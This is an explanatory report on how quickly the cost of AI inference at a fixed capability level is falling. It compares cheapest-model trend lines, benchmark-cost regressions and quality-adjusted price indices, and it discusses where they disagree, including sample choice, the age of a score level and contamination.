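Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, break this down by subject. Costs fell 39–43% a quarter (7- to 10-fold a year) on the games and 50–52% a quarter (16- to 19-fold a year) on the mathematics benchmarks. Coarser data suggest that costs have fallen at a similar average rate since GPT-3's full release in November 2021.

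The spread is far narrower than 9 to 900, probably partly because the period is longer and partly because a model that is cheap per token no longer counts as cheap if it needs many tokens. The two reports also use mostly different benchmarks, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

Roodman and Bye also find that the cost of reaching a capability level falls fastest when the level is new. It falls 66% a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year, and 32% a quarter two years later, or 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors and better technology bring the price down.

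This would account for much of the pattern in the 2025 data. A line that covers only the first seven months of a capability level captures the steepest part of the decline, while a line that covers three years averages it with the flatter part. The thirteenfold rate would then be an average over levels of different ages, and may fit none of them well. If the log rate slides evenly from the 75-fold pace to the 4.7-fold pace over a new level's first two years, the cost falls about 350-fold in that time, compared with 169-fold at a constant thirteenfold rate. In the third year, the constant rate implies a further thirteenfold fall, but the cost would be falling less than fivefold.

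The best-known example from the report is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o3 reached it in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, which Roodman and Bye give as a 725-fold drop. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeats the example to illustrate the thirteenfold average, but the drop works out to about 80-fold a year, far above that average. It fits the early rate of 75-fold because the score was new when the period began.

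The model's name is probably wrong too. Roodman and Bye date o3 to January 31, 2025, but Epoch AI's capabilities index data lists its release as April 16. OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini on January 31, so they almost certainly mean that model. Altman made the same kind of mistake with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The mistake matters less here, provided the cost and the date both belong to o3-mini. If the cost belonged to the full o3, the period would be about 15 months and the yearly rate of decline nearly 200-fold.

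*What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post by the software consultancy CatalystNeuro, estimates a faster decline for the latest year. Using Artificial Analysis's measurements of cost per task, it puts the price of a given level of performance at about a thirtieth of what it was a year before. This figure covers only one year, so it deserves less weight than Roodman's.

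### Halving every two months

An analysis from the summer of 2025 found a faster decline on two coding benchmarks. One of them, WeirdML, has 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, and a model gets up to five attempts at each, seeing the result of its code after every try. The analysts ran every major model still on sale. They then recorded, month by month, the cost of the cheapest model at each accuracy level from 5% to 55%, in steps of five points. To combine the levels, they divided each cost by the cost when a model first reached that level, then fitted one line to all the levels.

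Their main estimate is that the cost halves about every two months, which is a 64-fold fall per year. But they fitted the line in three ways, and the estimate depends heavily on which fit is used.

| Fitting method | WeirdML halving time | Annual factor | Aider Polyglot halving time | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest errors in cost | 2.37 months | 33 | 2.43 months | 31 |
| Errors in both | 1.99 months | 65 | 1.41 months | 365 |
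| Smallest errors in time | 1.67 months | 146 | 1.03 months | 3,200 |

The second benchmark, Aider Polyglot, has 225 difficult programming exercises in six languages. The analysts used it as a check, and its data go back only about a year.

The top row uses ordinary least squares, which assumes that the dates are right and the costs are noisy. The bottom row assumes the opposite. The ratio of the two results equals r², the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, so noisier data puts the results further apart. For WeirdML the ratio is 1.67/2.37, or 0.70. For Aider Polyglot it is only 0.42, so a steady trend accounts for less than half of the variation in cost.

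The analysts used the middle method for their headline figure. The top row is better for predicting a cost from a date, because release dates are known to the day and most of the scatter comes from which models happened to be on sale at what price. Epoch AI's 2025 lines also use ordinary least squares, so they should be compared with the top row. That method gives similar declines for the two coding benchmarks, 33- and 31-fold a year, both below the median of 46-fold in the per-token data.

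The way the analysts dated prices can also overstate the rate of decline. They ran the models in 2025, mostly in June, but assigned the 2025 prices to the models' original release dates. Sellers seldom change the price of an old proprietary model, but they do cut prices on open-weight ones. In the analysts' example, matching GPT-4's accuracy cost about $0.60 a task with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and $0.0014 with the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, a 430-fold fall. Llama 3.3 came out in December 2024, 18 months after that version of GPT-4, which makes the rate 57-fold a year. Counting to June 2025, when the price was measured, makes it 21-fold a year. The analysts say open-weight models matter little to their results before 2025, so the effect on the whole trend should be smaller than in this example.

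They also warn that the order of releases can distort a trend line that starts from the cost of the first model to reach a score. OpenAI released o1-preview and the much cheaper o1-mini on the same day. Had o1-preview come out a day earlier, the line for 35% accuracy would have begun with a huge price cut, even though the models themselves would have been the same. Using one price per month reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

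### The dispute over catch-up progress

The same method has been used to estimate catch-up algorithmic progress, which is how quickly the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls after someone first reaches that level. This led to a public argument about whether the method can be trusted at all. The estimate measures computation rather than price and leaves out hardware, but it also uses a line through the record lows at each score, so most of the objections apply to inference prices as well.

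The estimate combined Epoch AI's figures for training computation with scores on Artificial Analysis's index, which was then an average of ten benchmarks. At every five-point step on the index, it fitted a line to the models that had reached that level with less computation than any earlier model. The weighted average of the slopes was 57-fold a year, rounded to 60, and the median was 16-fold. An older, widely used estimate that considered only the main phase of training was about threefold.

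One critic argued that inefficient starting models had inflated the result. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 used so much computation for what they could do that almost any competent successor would look like a breakthrough. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to score 45. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less computation, by Epoch AI's estimate. The author had already acknowledged that a week of algorithmic progress could not explain the difference.

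In response, the author reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. Three levels that contained neither model had rates of 16- to 26-fold. The critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause, but still thought that 57 to 44 was a large drop from removing what was effectively one model, Grok 3.

The objection is stronger when applied to the whole score level of 45 than to Grok 3 alone. The line for that level falls 30,000-fold a year, based on six models spanning less than seven months. Even without Grok 3, it falls more than 3,000-fold a year. Leaving out this level and keeping the author's weights for the other eight reduces the weighted average to about 25-fold a year. The median is the safer summary, and the author's critic also preferred it.

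The critic's broader complaint was that the method is too sensitive to small choices. It gives 2-fold at one level and 30,000-fold at another, and even more absurd numbers when the author included models with poor data. The author agreed that nobody should trust any particular number from it. But most of the rates were well above threefold, and both the author and the critic thought this was enough to rule out the old figure as a description of catch-up.

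They also agreed that benchmark tuning and leaked test questions favour later models and so exaggerate the rate of decline. The author accepted this as an important limitation but had no correction for it. The effect on prices could be large. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that excluding benchmarks flagged for contamination moved a price index by 0.49 log points a year.

How to count reasoning models was harder to settle. The critic pointed out that they use less computation in training but more each time they answer, so a fall in training computation overstates the fall in total cost. The author first responded that algorithmic progress consists of new techniques like this one, but granted that the trade between training and inference could make some comparisons unfair. The critic's point applies equally to per-token prices.

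The author and the critic ended up with similar estimates. The author's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate was between 2- and 200-fold. Both then forecast how much less computation would be needed by September 2026 to match a DeepSeek model from September 2025. The author's central guess was a 20-fold reduction, and the critic's was about 13-fold, with an 80% range of roughly 4- to 63-fold. The critic added that this measure would probably overstate real catch-up progress.

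The author also applied the method to prices per token. The annual decline ranged from 3.4-fold at the lowest score level to 970-fold at a score of 40, with a median of 37-fold, close to the 46-fold in Epoch AI's data. But the author considered these prices a poor substitute for the cost of running the benchmark, and deferred to Gundlach and colleagues, who had found that this cost fell only 5- to 10-fold a year.

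## Measuring the decline from the cost of running a whole benchmark

Prices per token don't reflect how many tokens a model uses, so Gundlach and colleagues at MIT instead estimated the cost of running each model through a whole benchmark. Their paper, released in November 2025 and revised in March 2026, estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed score has fallen about 5- to 10-fold a year, far less than the median of 46-fold in Epoch AI's per-token data. But the range depends on which models and scores they include, and other choices in the same paper give rates from 1.2- to 31-fold.

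### What a benchmark run costs

The cost of a run is the number of tokens of each type multiplied by that type's price, added up across types. The token counts come from Epoch AI, which tests models itself and publishes the number of input and output tokens. The prices come from Internet Archive copies of Artificial Analysis's web pages from April 2024 to November 2025. Using archived prices avoids a flaw in the coding analysis from the summer of 2025, which used 2025 prices for older models.

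Gundlach and colleagues added a data point whenever a model's price changed. GPQA Diamond, their largest sample, has 138 data points for 93 models. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, has only 21 for 19 models. The third benchmark, OTIS Mock AIME, consists of practice problems for the AIME mathematics competition.

The paper excludes price increases on existing models, which it attributes mostly to cheap sellers dropping an old model. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure progress, but the paper still counts price cuts, so the rule biases the estimate towards a faster decline, at least when the sample includes every model.

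The cost of cached input was harder to estimate because the archived pages don't list prices for it. This hardly matters on GPQA Diamond, where there is about one cached token for every twenty fresh ones, and each costs about a tenth as much. On SWE-bench Verified, cached input is a significant part of the cost, and Gundlach and colleagues had to apply current cache prices to the whole period. The error is probably small, because developers of proprietary models rarely change a model's price after release, and the data contain only one such change.

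### The regression

The main equation is

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t + error

where t is time in years. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the cost for models with the same score. In base-ten logarithms, a β₂ of −0.725 means that the cost is divided by 10^0.725, or 5.3, every year.

The logit of a score Y, written as a fraction, is

logit(Y) = ln(Y / (1 − Y))

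A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has 2.20 and 99% has 4.60, so going from 90% to 99% raises the logit slightly more than going from 50% to 90%. The logit suits a test with a maximum score because each tenfold increase in spending can't keep adding the same number of points, but it might keep adding the same amount to the logit.

Gundlach and colleagues have some evidence that the logit of a benchmark score rises linearly with the logarithm of the price. Earlier research found that scores follow an S-shaped logistic curve as training computation grows, so the logit rises linearly with the logarithm of that computation. The computation needed to produce a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in the model, and training computation is roughly proportional to the square of that number. The logit should then also rise linearly with the logarithm of inference computation,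 and so with the logarithm of the price. On the GPQA Diamond frontier, spending ten times as much at a given date raised the logit by 0.57, enough to take a score from 50% to 64%, or from 80% to 88%.

This argument is about larger models. It applies less well to reasoning models, because much of their extra cost comes from generating more text. Gundlach and colleagues also cite work on longer reasoning, which found that scores rise with the logarithm of the computation spent on answering until they approach the maximum. A more serious limitation is that the equation has a single β₂, so it treats the cost as falling equally fast at every score.

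### Rates for three benchmarks

For their main results, Gundlach and colleagues used only models on the price-performance frontier. They dropped a model if an earlier one scored higher and cost less to run, because a buyer who cares about cost would have no reason to choose the later one. The table also shows the results without this filter, and with open-weight models alone.

| Benchmark | Models included | Annual reduction factor | 90% interval | Data points |
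|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Frontier | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| GPQA Diamond | Frontier, open-weight only | 4.6 | 2.2 to 9.6 | 35 |
| GPQA Diamond | All | 3.8 | 2.1 to 6.8 | 135 |
| GPQA Diamond | All open-weight | 1.2 | 0.6 to 2.4 | 72 |
| AIME | Frontier | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| AIME | Frontier, open-weight only | 4.7 | 1.9 to 11.3 | 30 |
| AIME | All | 7.0 | 3.7 to 13.2 | 109 |
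| AIME | All open-weight | 2.7 | 1.4 to 5.2 | 55 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Frontier | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | All | 1.6 | 0.4 to 6.9 | 21 |

A factor below 1 means that the cost rose, so the interval for the SWE-bench Verified frontier runs from a rise of about 1.5-fold a year to a fall of 32-fold a year. This range includes the possibility that the cost did not change, so the estimate of 4.7 is not good evidence that coding work is getting cheaper at that rate. This benchmark has no open-weight estimate because nearly all the models Epoch AI had tested on it were proprietary.

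The GPQA Diamond interval is much narrower, but it is still wide for a forecast. Over three years, its lower end compounds to a 15-fold fall and its upper end to about 1,500-fold. The AIME rate is more than twice the GPQA Diamond rate, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance.

The intervals are probably also too narrow. The regression treats the errors as independent, but a model whose price changed appears more than once, and Claude 3.7 appears once for each of several reasoning settings. A model that is unusually expensive for its score before a price change will probably still be unusually expensive after it.

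### Running the regression in reverse

Gundlach and colleagues also ran the regression the other way round, predicting the logit of the score from the date and the cost. They did this to find out how much of the improvement in scores goes along with higher spending, but the coefficients imply a second set of price declines. On the GPQA Diamond frontier, a year of progress added 0.68 to the logit at a fixed cost, while a tenfold increase in spending added 0.57. A year of progress was therefore worth 0.68/0.57, or 1.19, tenfold increases in spending:

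10^(0.68/0.57) = about 16-fold a year

The same calculation gives about 29-fold a year for AIME and 17-fold for SWE-bench Verified. (The paper doesn't state the base of its logarithms, but only base ten fits its other results.)

So the same 53 data points give a decline of 5.3- or 16-fold a year, depending on the equation. As with the coding benchmarks, the fits differ because the original equation attributes all the scatter to cost, while the reversed one attributes it all to the score. Both are noisy, since two runs of the same test can differ by a few points and sellers charge different prices for similar models. The best estimate is probably somewhere in between, which would make 5- to 10-fold the low end of what the data support. The original equation is still better for predicting a model's cost from its measured score.

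### Which models to include

Including models that are not on the frontier lowers the rate of decline on every benchmark, from 5.3 to 3.8 on GPQA Diamond and from 11.7 to 7.0 on AIME. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers often have other goals, such as speed or abilities that the benchmark doesn't test. A model that looks like poor value on GPQA Diamond may be good value for writing code.

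The filter also makes the line steeper. An early model stays in the frontier sample unless one of its few predecessors beat it, but a model from late 2025 stays only if no earlier model released since April 2024 beat it. Poor-value models are therefore more likely to remain in the sample at the start of the period than at the end. The filtered trend still suits a buyer who always looks for the best deal, because cheaper options do accumulate, but it is a weaker measure of how much better value the typical new model is.

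The choice between counting only frontier models and counting all models matters most for open-weight models. On GPQA Diamond, the cost falls 4.6-fold a year for open-weight models on the frontier but 1.2-fold for all open-weight models, with an interval for the second figure from a 1.6-fold rise to a 2.4-fold fall. Both figures cover the same months, so someone could cite the same paper as evidence either that AI is getting much cheaper or that its price has barely moved.

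An earlier analysis by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, which used prices per token, found a similar gap. They wrote that they did not quite know why it existed in a competitive market. They noted that some models exist for research or prestige, and those can stay on a price list without many buyers. The frontier sample is the right one for measuring how cheaply somebody can get a given result. The full sample shows that the same rate may not apply to the particular model a company uses.

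Restricting the frontier to open-weight models makes little difference to the rate of decline on GPQA Diamond, but lowers it from 11.7 to 4.7 on AIME. Gundlach and colleagues take the slower decline as a sign that profit margins on proprietary models have been falling. It could also come from differences in quality. In November 2025, open-weight models made up most of the cheap and middle parts of the GPQA Diamond frontier, while the highest scores mostly belonged to proprietary models. If costs fall faster at high scores, a sample with fewer high scores will show a slower decline even if margins haven't changed.

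### Faster declines at higher scores

Costs seem to fall faster at high scores. Gundlach and colleagues divided the GPQA Diamond models into bands by score and fitted a separate line to the cheapest models in each. The cost fell about 31-fold a year in the highest band and only 1.7-fold in the lowest, so the 5.3-fold rate from the main regression doesn't describe either band. At their own rates, work that used to cost a dollar would cost a tenth of a cent after two years in the highest band and 35 cents in the lowest.

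The fit is poor between 40% and 60%, where the cost dropped suddenly. Open-weight models show no such drop, so Gundlach and colleagues suspect that competition caused it. The top band may not be reliable either. When one of them tried the earlier per-token method on GPQA Diamond, the band above 70% contained only two points, which a line always fits perfectly.

The paper suggests that this pattern may arise because developers of more capable models make greater use of distillation, or of designs in which only part of the model works on each token. But models also reached the high scores most recently, and Roodman and Bye found that costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a level. Costs in the lowest band may therefore have fallen more slowly simply because models reached it earlier.

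Epoch AI's price data support this. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell 75-fold in the year before the MIT data begin, but only about fourfold between the start of the MIT data and December 2024.

MMLU shows the same contrast within a single year. The price of GPT-3's score, which dates from 2021, went from $0.13 in April 2024 to $0.07 in October, or 3.7-fold a year. The price of GPT-4's much higher score went from $7.50 in May 2024 to $0.18 the following February, about 160-fold a year. (Both periods are short, so neither rate is precise.)

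The forecast depends on whether the cost of reaching a high score falls quickly because the score is new or because it is difficult. If newness is the cause, the decline in today's top band should slow to a few-fold a year as the band ages. If the cause is something about capable models, the decline could stay fast for longer. The data can't show which explanation is right, because they cover nineteen months and include no high scores that are old.

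### Why the estimates are lower than Epoch AI's

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for finding a slower decline than Epoch AI did in 2025. They count the tokens each model uses, their data start later and so miss any unusually rapid price falls early in the market, and they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

Counting tokens clearly matters for reasoning models, but Epoch AI left these models out of its 2025 analysis for this reason. It also checked whether the total cost of an evaluation fell more slowly than the price per token. In the six trends it could estimate, the two fell at similar rates. The largest gap was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on GPQA Diamond, where the price per token fell 400-fold a year and the cost of the evaluation fell 200-fold. Halving a 46-fold rate would give 23-fold, which is still well above 5- or 10-fold.

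The MIT group's earlier work also suggests that estimates differ for reasons other than token counts. A regression on per-token prices for open-weight models gave a decline of only 3- to 4-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues then used similar data but grouped the models by their score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and tracked the lowest price in each group. These rates ranged from 7- to 28-fold a year and averaged about 12-fold. Changing the method and the sample made roughly a threefold difference, even though the way of counting tokens stayed the same.

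The later starting date is an even weaker explanation. When Epoch AI removed its prices from before 2024, the median decline rose from about 50-fold a year to 200-fold. If prices had fallen unusually fast in the early market, the median should have gone down. This isn't a clean test, because removing the early prices also shortens the lines, and short lines tend to give extreme rates. But Roodman and Bye, who measure the cost of an answer, found a similar average decline going back to November 2021.

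The end of the period may matter more than the start. Epoch AI's prices stop in February 2025, after a year of very steep falls, while the MIT data continue for another nine months. In their earlier analysis, Gundlach and colleagues thought that the overall decline was slowing towards the open-weight rate. A longer period also averages out sudden drops. At one point, a model that cost $0.10 to run on AIME matched the score of a model that had cost $1 three months before. Over a year, that pace would be a 10,000-fold decline, compared with 11.7-fold in the regression.

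Adding models makes an estimate steadier because it depends less on a single release such as Phi 4. There is no obvious reason why adding them would lower the estimate, since an extra model could be a cheap early one, which would flatten the line, or a cheap late one, which would steepen it.

A good part of the gap probably comes from how new the score levels are, a difference missing from the list. Epoch AI started a new line whenever a model set a record score, while the MIT regression mixes new levels with old ones that had already become cheap. In the regression's highest score band, where the levels are new, the decline is 31-fold a year, not far from Epoch AI's median of 46.

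In February 2026, Epoch AI moved towards the lower figures, putting the general trend at 5- to 10-fold a year. It acknowledged that its 2025 estimate was not ideal evidence, partly because that estimate was probably more susceptible than most to developers training for the benchmarks. Roodman's later figure of 13-fold a year falls between the MIT rates from the original and reversed regressions for both GPQA Diamond and AIME.

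Gundlach and colleagues have published their data and code, so other researchers could test some of these explanations. They could rerun the regression on the same models with prices per token to isolate the effect of token counts, and end it in February 2025 to see how much the later months affect the result. The effect of the early market is harder to isolate because the archived prices only begin in April 2024.

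## Building a price index that adjusts for quality

A single release can change the lowest price at a given score overnight. Suppose that a hundred equally good models cost $10 per million tokens, and a new company starts selling another for $1. The lowest price has fallen tenfold, but the average of all 101 prices has fallen by only 2.3%. (This is the geometric average, which treats a halving and a doubling as equal and opposite.) A price index tracks the average. Indices that adjust for quality show inference prices falling roughly 1.4- to 3.4-fold a year, well below most estimates based on the cheapest model.

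Economists want the average because they estimate how much an economy produces by dividing spending on each product by its price index. If spending on inference doubles in a year and the price halves, output has quadrupled, but a statistical agency whose index missed the price fall would record only a doubling. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) reports that no official index yet captures the fall in AI prices.

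### Matched models and hedonic regression

A matched-model index tracks each model's price from month to month and averages the changes. This holds quality constant, because a model's abilities are fixed at release. But a new model has no earlier price, so it joins the index only in its second month on sale, and the index never compares its price with that of the model it replaced.

A hedonic index compares the prices of models that differ in quality. It uses regression to estimate how much more buyers pay for a better model at a given time, then subtracts that premium from the prices of new models.

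In the example below, three models go on sale a year apart. Each starts at $10 per million tokens, gradually falls to $9.50 and leaves the market when its successor is released. The hedonic index assumes that a model with twice the capability normally costs twice as much.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Price at launch | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
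| Price a year later | $9.50 | $9.50 | $9.50 |
| Matched-model index at launch | 100 | 95 | 90 |
| Hedonic index at launch | 100 | 50 | 25 |

The matched-model index falls 5% a year because each model's price falls by that much. The hedonic index halves every year because each new model offers twice the capability for the same price. How fast the hedonic index falls depends on the assumed price premium for capability. If twice the capability cost only 1.41 times as much, the index would fall from 100 to 71 after one year and to 50 after two.

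According to Zhu, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models for software in the consumer price index, without a hedonic adjustment. In *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) found that software made an unprecedented contribution to the rise in US core inflation between November 2025 and March 2026. Zhu points out that matched models caused a similar problem earlier with microprocessors, when the official index understated their price decline once chipmakers stopped cutting the prices of existing chips.

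### A hedonic index of list prices

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, calculated both kinds of index from the same data. The full collection has 21,024 list prices, mostly recovered from archived web pages, for 3,208 models from 86 sellers. Zhu measured capability using 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. Only 500 models had both a price and a capability estimate, and the main results cover January 2025 to July 2026.

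No benchmark has scored every model, so Zhu borrowed a method from educational testing, where examiners often have to compare students who sat different exams:

logit(score) = a · (θ − d) + error

Here θ is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting the equation to all the scores at once gives each model a single θ. Ten anchor benchmarks, which have scores from both older and newer models, put the generations on one scale.

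The price regression is

ln(price) = α + β · θ + δₜ + error

The coefficient β is the premium for capability, and δₜ is a separate effect for each month. The monthly change in δₜ is the price change at constant capability. Zhu estimates the regression over a 13-month window, keeps only the latest monthly change, and then moves the window forward a month. This lets the premium vary over time, which matters because it roughly halved over the period.

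The matched-model index falls by 0.07 log points a year, or 7%. The hedonic index falls by 0.51 log points a year, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.89. This means that quality-adjusted prices fall by a factor of about 1.67 a year, with an interval from 1.1 to 2.4.

Zhu can split the hedonic decline exactly into two parts:

change in δ = change in average ln(price) − β · (change in average θ)

The average list price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year. Their average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations over the eighteen months, which at the estimated premium is equivalent to a price fall of 0.58 a year. The quality-adjusted price therefore changed by 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51 a year, and the whole decline came from better models at similar prices. Bontadini and colleagues propose that the national accounts make the same distinction between rising capability and falling nominal prices.

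The interval understates the uncertainty because the capability scores are themselves estimates. Errors in the scores make the premium for capability look smaller than it is. Two equally good models will tend to have similar prices, so if their estimated scores differ, the regression will show price rising too little with capability. Underestimating the premium also makes the estimated price decline too slow.

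Zhu tried three ways of handling the uncertainty in the capability estimates. The main method, chosen in advance, draws 20 plausible values for each model's capability and combines the results, giving a decline of 0.51 a year. It ignores prices when making the draws, which reduces the premium to about 61% of what the best estimates give. Treating the best estimates as exact gives a decline of 0.89. Regression calibration, a compromise, gives 0.75 by pulling uncertain estimates towards the average for models that appeared in the same month. Zhu doesn't know which method is right. But the main one has a known bias towards a slow decline, so 0.51 is better seen as a cautious figure than as the middle of the range, at least when all the benchmarks are included.

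### Two months with half the decline

The hedonic index dropped in steps as new models appeared. Half of the total decline came in February and September 2025. The index fell about 21% in September, and Zhu attributes most of that drop to two small OpenAI models, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini contributed to the February drop. Models already on sale hardly moved the index in either month.

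The index's entire decline happened in 2025, at a pace of about 2.4-fold a year. From January to July 2026 it was roughly flat, rising by 0.05 in logs, with an interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28. The 1.67 average therefore describes neither period well. The data end before OpenAI and Anthropic cut their list prices later in 2026, so the flat period may have been short.

With so few steps, the choice of months matters. Starting in February instead of January 2025 leaves out one of the two big drops and lowers the rate from 0.51 to 0.43. Adding August 2026 raises it to 0.73, the headline figure in the first version of the paper. Zhu withdrew that figure because August was the only month with prices from live web pages, which listed many models that the archive had missed. Among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median price change was zero. Zhu decided this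 after seeing the August result, which is normally suspicious, but the evidence for the decision is strong.

Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task by multiplying each model's price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. Three versions of this index rose by 0.31, rose by 0.79 and fell by 0.48 a year. All their intervals include zero, so the data neither establish nor rule out a decline in the price per task. Artificial Analysis had measured the token counts only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to all the earlier months. The series also covers only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of an answer falls thirteenfold a year, so it can't test that estimate.

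### Suspect benchmarks

A hedonic index is also vulnerable to leaked test questions, which make newer models look better than they are. A model trained on a benchmark's questions would score higher on it than its scores on other benchmarks would predict. Zhu checked the ten anchors for this pattern.

The cleanest test is to compare models released before a benchmark came out with models released after it. This was impossible for seven of the anchors because they are older than nearly all the models. Zhu instead compared models by year of release, and six of the nine anchors with enough data looked suspect: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, the school mathematics test GSM8K, and three tests of common sense and school science (HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC). Many of the estimates based on the cheapest model also use MMLU and GPQA Diamond.

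This doesn't prove contamination, since models from different years also differ in other ways. But Zhu could measure how much the suspect benchmarks matter by refitting the capability scale without them. The table gives the yearly fall in log price, with 95% intervals, and negative numbers mean the price rose.

| Treatment of uncertain capability | All ten anchors | Without the six suspect anchors |
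|---|---|---|
| Random draws (main method) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Best estimates treated as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

Removing the six benchmarks cuts the estimated rate by more than half in the bottom two rows. The cut in the top row is smaller, and its interval includes zero. All three estimates are then around 1.4- to 1.5-fold a year, still about five times the matched-model rate in logs. Yet the ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order.

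An index can change this much even if the models' ranking stays the same, because it depends on how far apart they are in quality. Suppose a basic model costs $2 and a better one costs $4. A year later, a third model that is better than both is released at $4.

- If the three models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3, one point of capability doubles the price. The newest model would have cost $8 in the old market, so the price at constant quality has halved.
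- If the capabilities are 0, 2 and 3, it takes two points to double the price, and one point multiplies it by 1.41. The newest model would have cost $5.66, so the price has fallen by only 29%.

The order is the same in both cases, but the log rate is twice as high in the first. The pattern was similar in Zhu's data. If we treat the best estimates as exact, removing the suspect benchmarks barely changed the gain in average capability, from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations, but roughly halved the price premium per standard deviation, from 1.00 to 0.48 in logs.

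Two capability scales can rank models in much the same order and still give very different price declines. Zhu's scale has a correlation of 0.93 with Epoch AI's capabilities index, but even agreement this close, which researchers often cite to defend a scale, doesn't show that the resulting price decline is accurate. The audit can't establish which set of anchors is better, because Zhu used the same data to identify the suspect anchors, and the remaining four may have problems of their own.

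### A faster decline with weights for usage

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, build a hedonic index as part of a study of how quickly AI models lose customers. They use weekly data from the OpenRouter marketplace for February 2024 to October 2026. Their regression controls for capability, speed, the amount of text a model can take in at once, whether it is a reasoning model and whether it is open-weight. They weight each model by the number of tokens it processed. The index falls 71% a year, a factor of about 3.4, or 1.24 in logs.

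Their matched-model index falls only 14% a year when unweighted. When weighted by usage, it rises about 11% a year, mainly because the developers of two popular models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, more than tripled their low introductory prices. Both studies therefore find that quality-adjusted prices fall because new models arrive, while the prices of existing models change little.

The two hedonic rates differ by 0.73 log points. About half of this gap may come from how the papers treat uncertainty, since Zhang and colleagues use a single capability value for each model. The closest equivalent in Zhu's paper is the figure of 0.89, which comes from treating the best estimates as exact.

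Weighting probably explains much of the rest, because Zhu counts every listing equally, including models that hardly anyone uses. On OpenRouter, the ten largest models account for 88% of the revenue in a typical week. The median frontier model loses half of its revenue share within twelve weeks of its launch period, but many old models stay on the price list long after their customers have left.

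Old models that stay on sale can hide a price decline. Suppose that model A from the first example is still sold at $9.50 when model B arrives at $10. At these prices, twice the capability costs only 5% more, so the hedonic index falls by just 5%, the same as the matched-model index, even if every buyer has moved to B. Weighting by usage reduces the influence of A's outdated price.

Weighting by tokens also gives popular newcomers more influence. In the example of the $1 model entering a market of $10 models, the unweighted index falls 2.3%, but the weighted index falls 68% if the newcomer takes half of all tokens.

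Zhu tested the effect of weighting on 56 models that had OpenRouter usage data for 2025. The index for this group fell by 1.94 in logs without weights and by 3.07 with them, or about 7-fold and 21-fold a year. The group is small and prices fell steeply that year, so the size of the effect may not apply to the whole market. Even the unweighted rate is far above 0.51, which suggests that restricting the sample to models people use also matters.

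The different periods are a less likely explanation. Extending Zhu's data back to February 2024 lowers the rate to 0.26, although this version assumes a constant premium for capability. However, the data from Zhang and colleagues continue for about three months after Zhu's end, and those months could have steepened their index. The effect of their extra controls is unclear.

The weighted index is the better measure of what buyers get for their money, but it has limits. OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing a line of code, while large companies with contracts and tested software probably move more slowly. The index also weights models by tokens, whereas a statistical agency would normally weight them by spending, so a cheap model that processes huge amounts of text can dominate the index while earning little. Finally, Zhang and colleagues support their capability scale partly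 with rank correlations, which Zhu's audit shows are a weak safeguard.

The average price that OpenRouter's customers paid per token fell by 17% a year, while the price at constant quality fell by 71% a year, because customers took most of the gain as better models rather than lower prices.

### The OECD's indicators

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes a third set of estimates. André, Bétin and colleagues (2025), in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*, report that their quality-adjusted index fell by about 80% in two years. Zhu gives the dates as March 2023 to January 2025, which is 22 months. A fivefold fall over 22 months is:

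5^(12/22) = 2.4-fold a year

People could easily mistake this for a fall of 80% a year, which would cut prices to a fifth of their level each year. The index also covers models that work with images and sound, and its weights come from an assumed pattern of demand.

An update in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) covers only language models. The index for these models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. The OECD warns that the cost of using AI may still rise, because agents use far more tokens for each task.

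The OECD's *AIKoD data*, a note on its methods, explains how it measures price and quality. It averages each model's price over all the companies that sell it, and quality over several benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA, both of which Zhu's audit flagged in some form. The blended price is the usual three-to-one mix, with an adjustment for hidden reasoning:

price = 0.75 × input price + 0.25 × output price × reasoning coefficient

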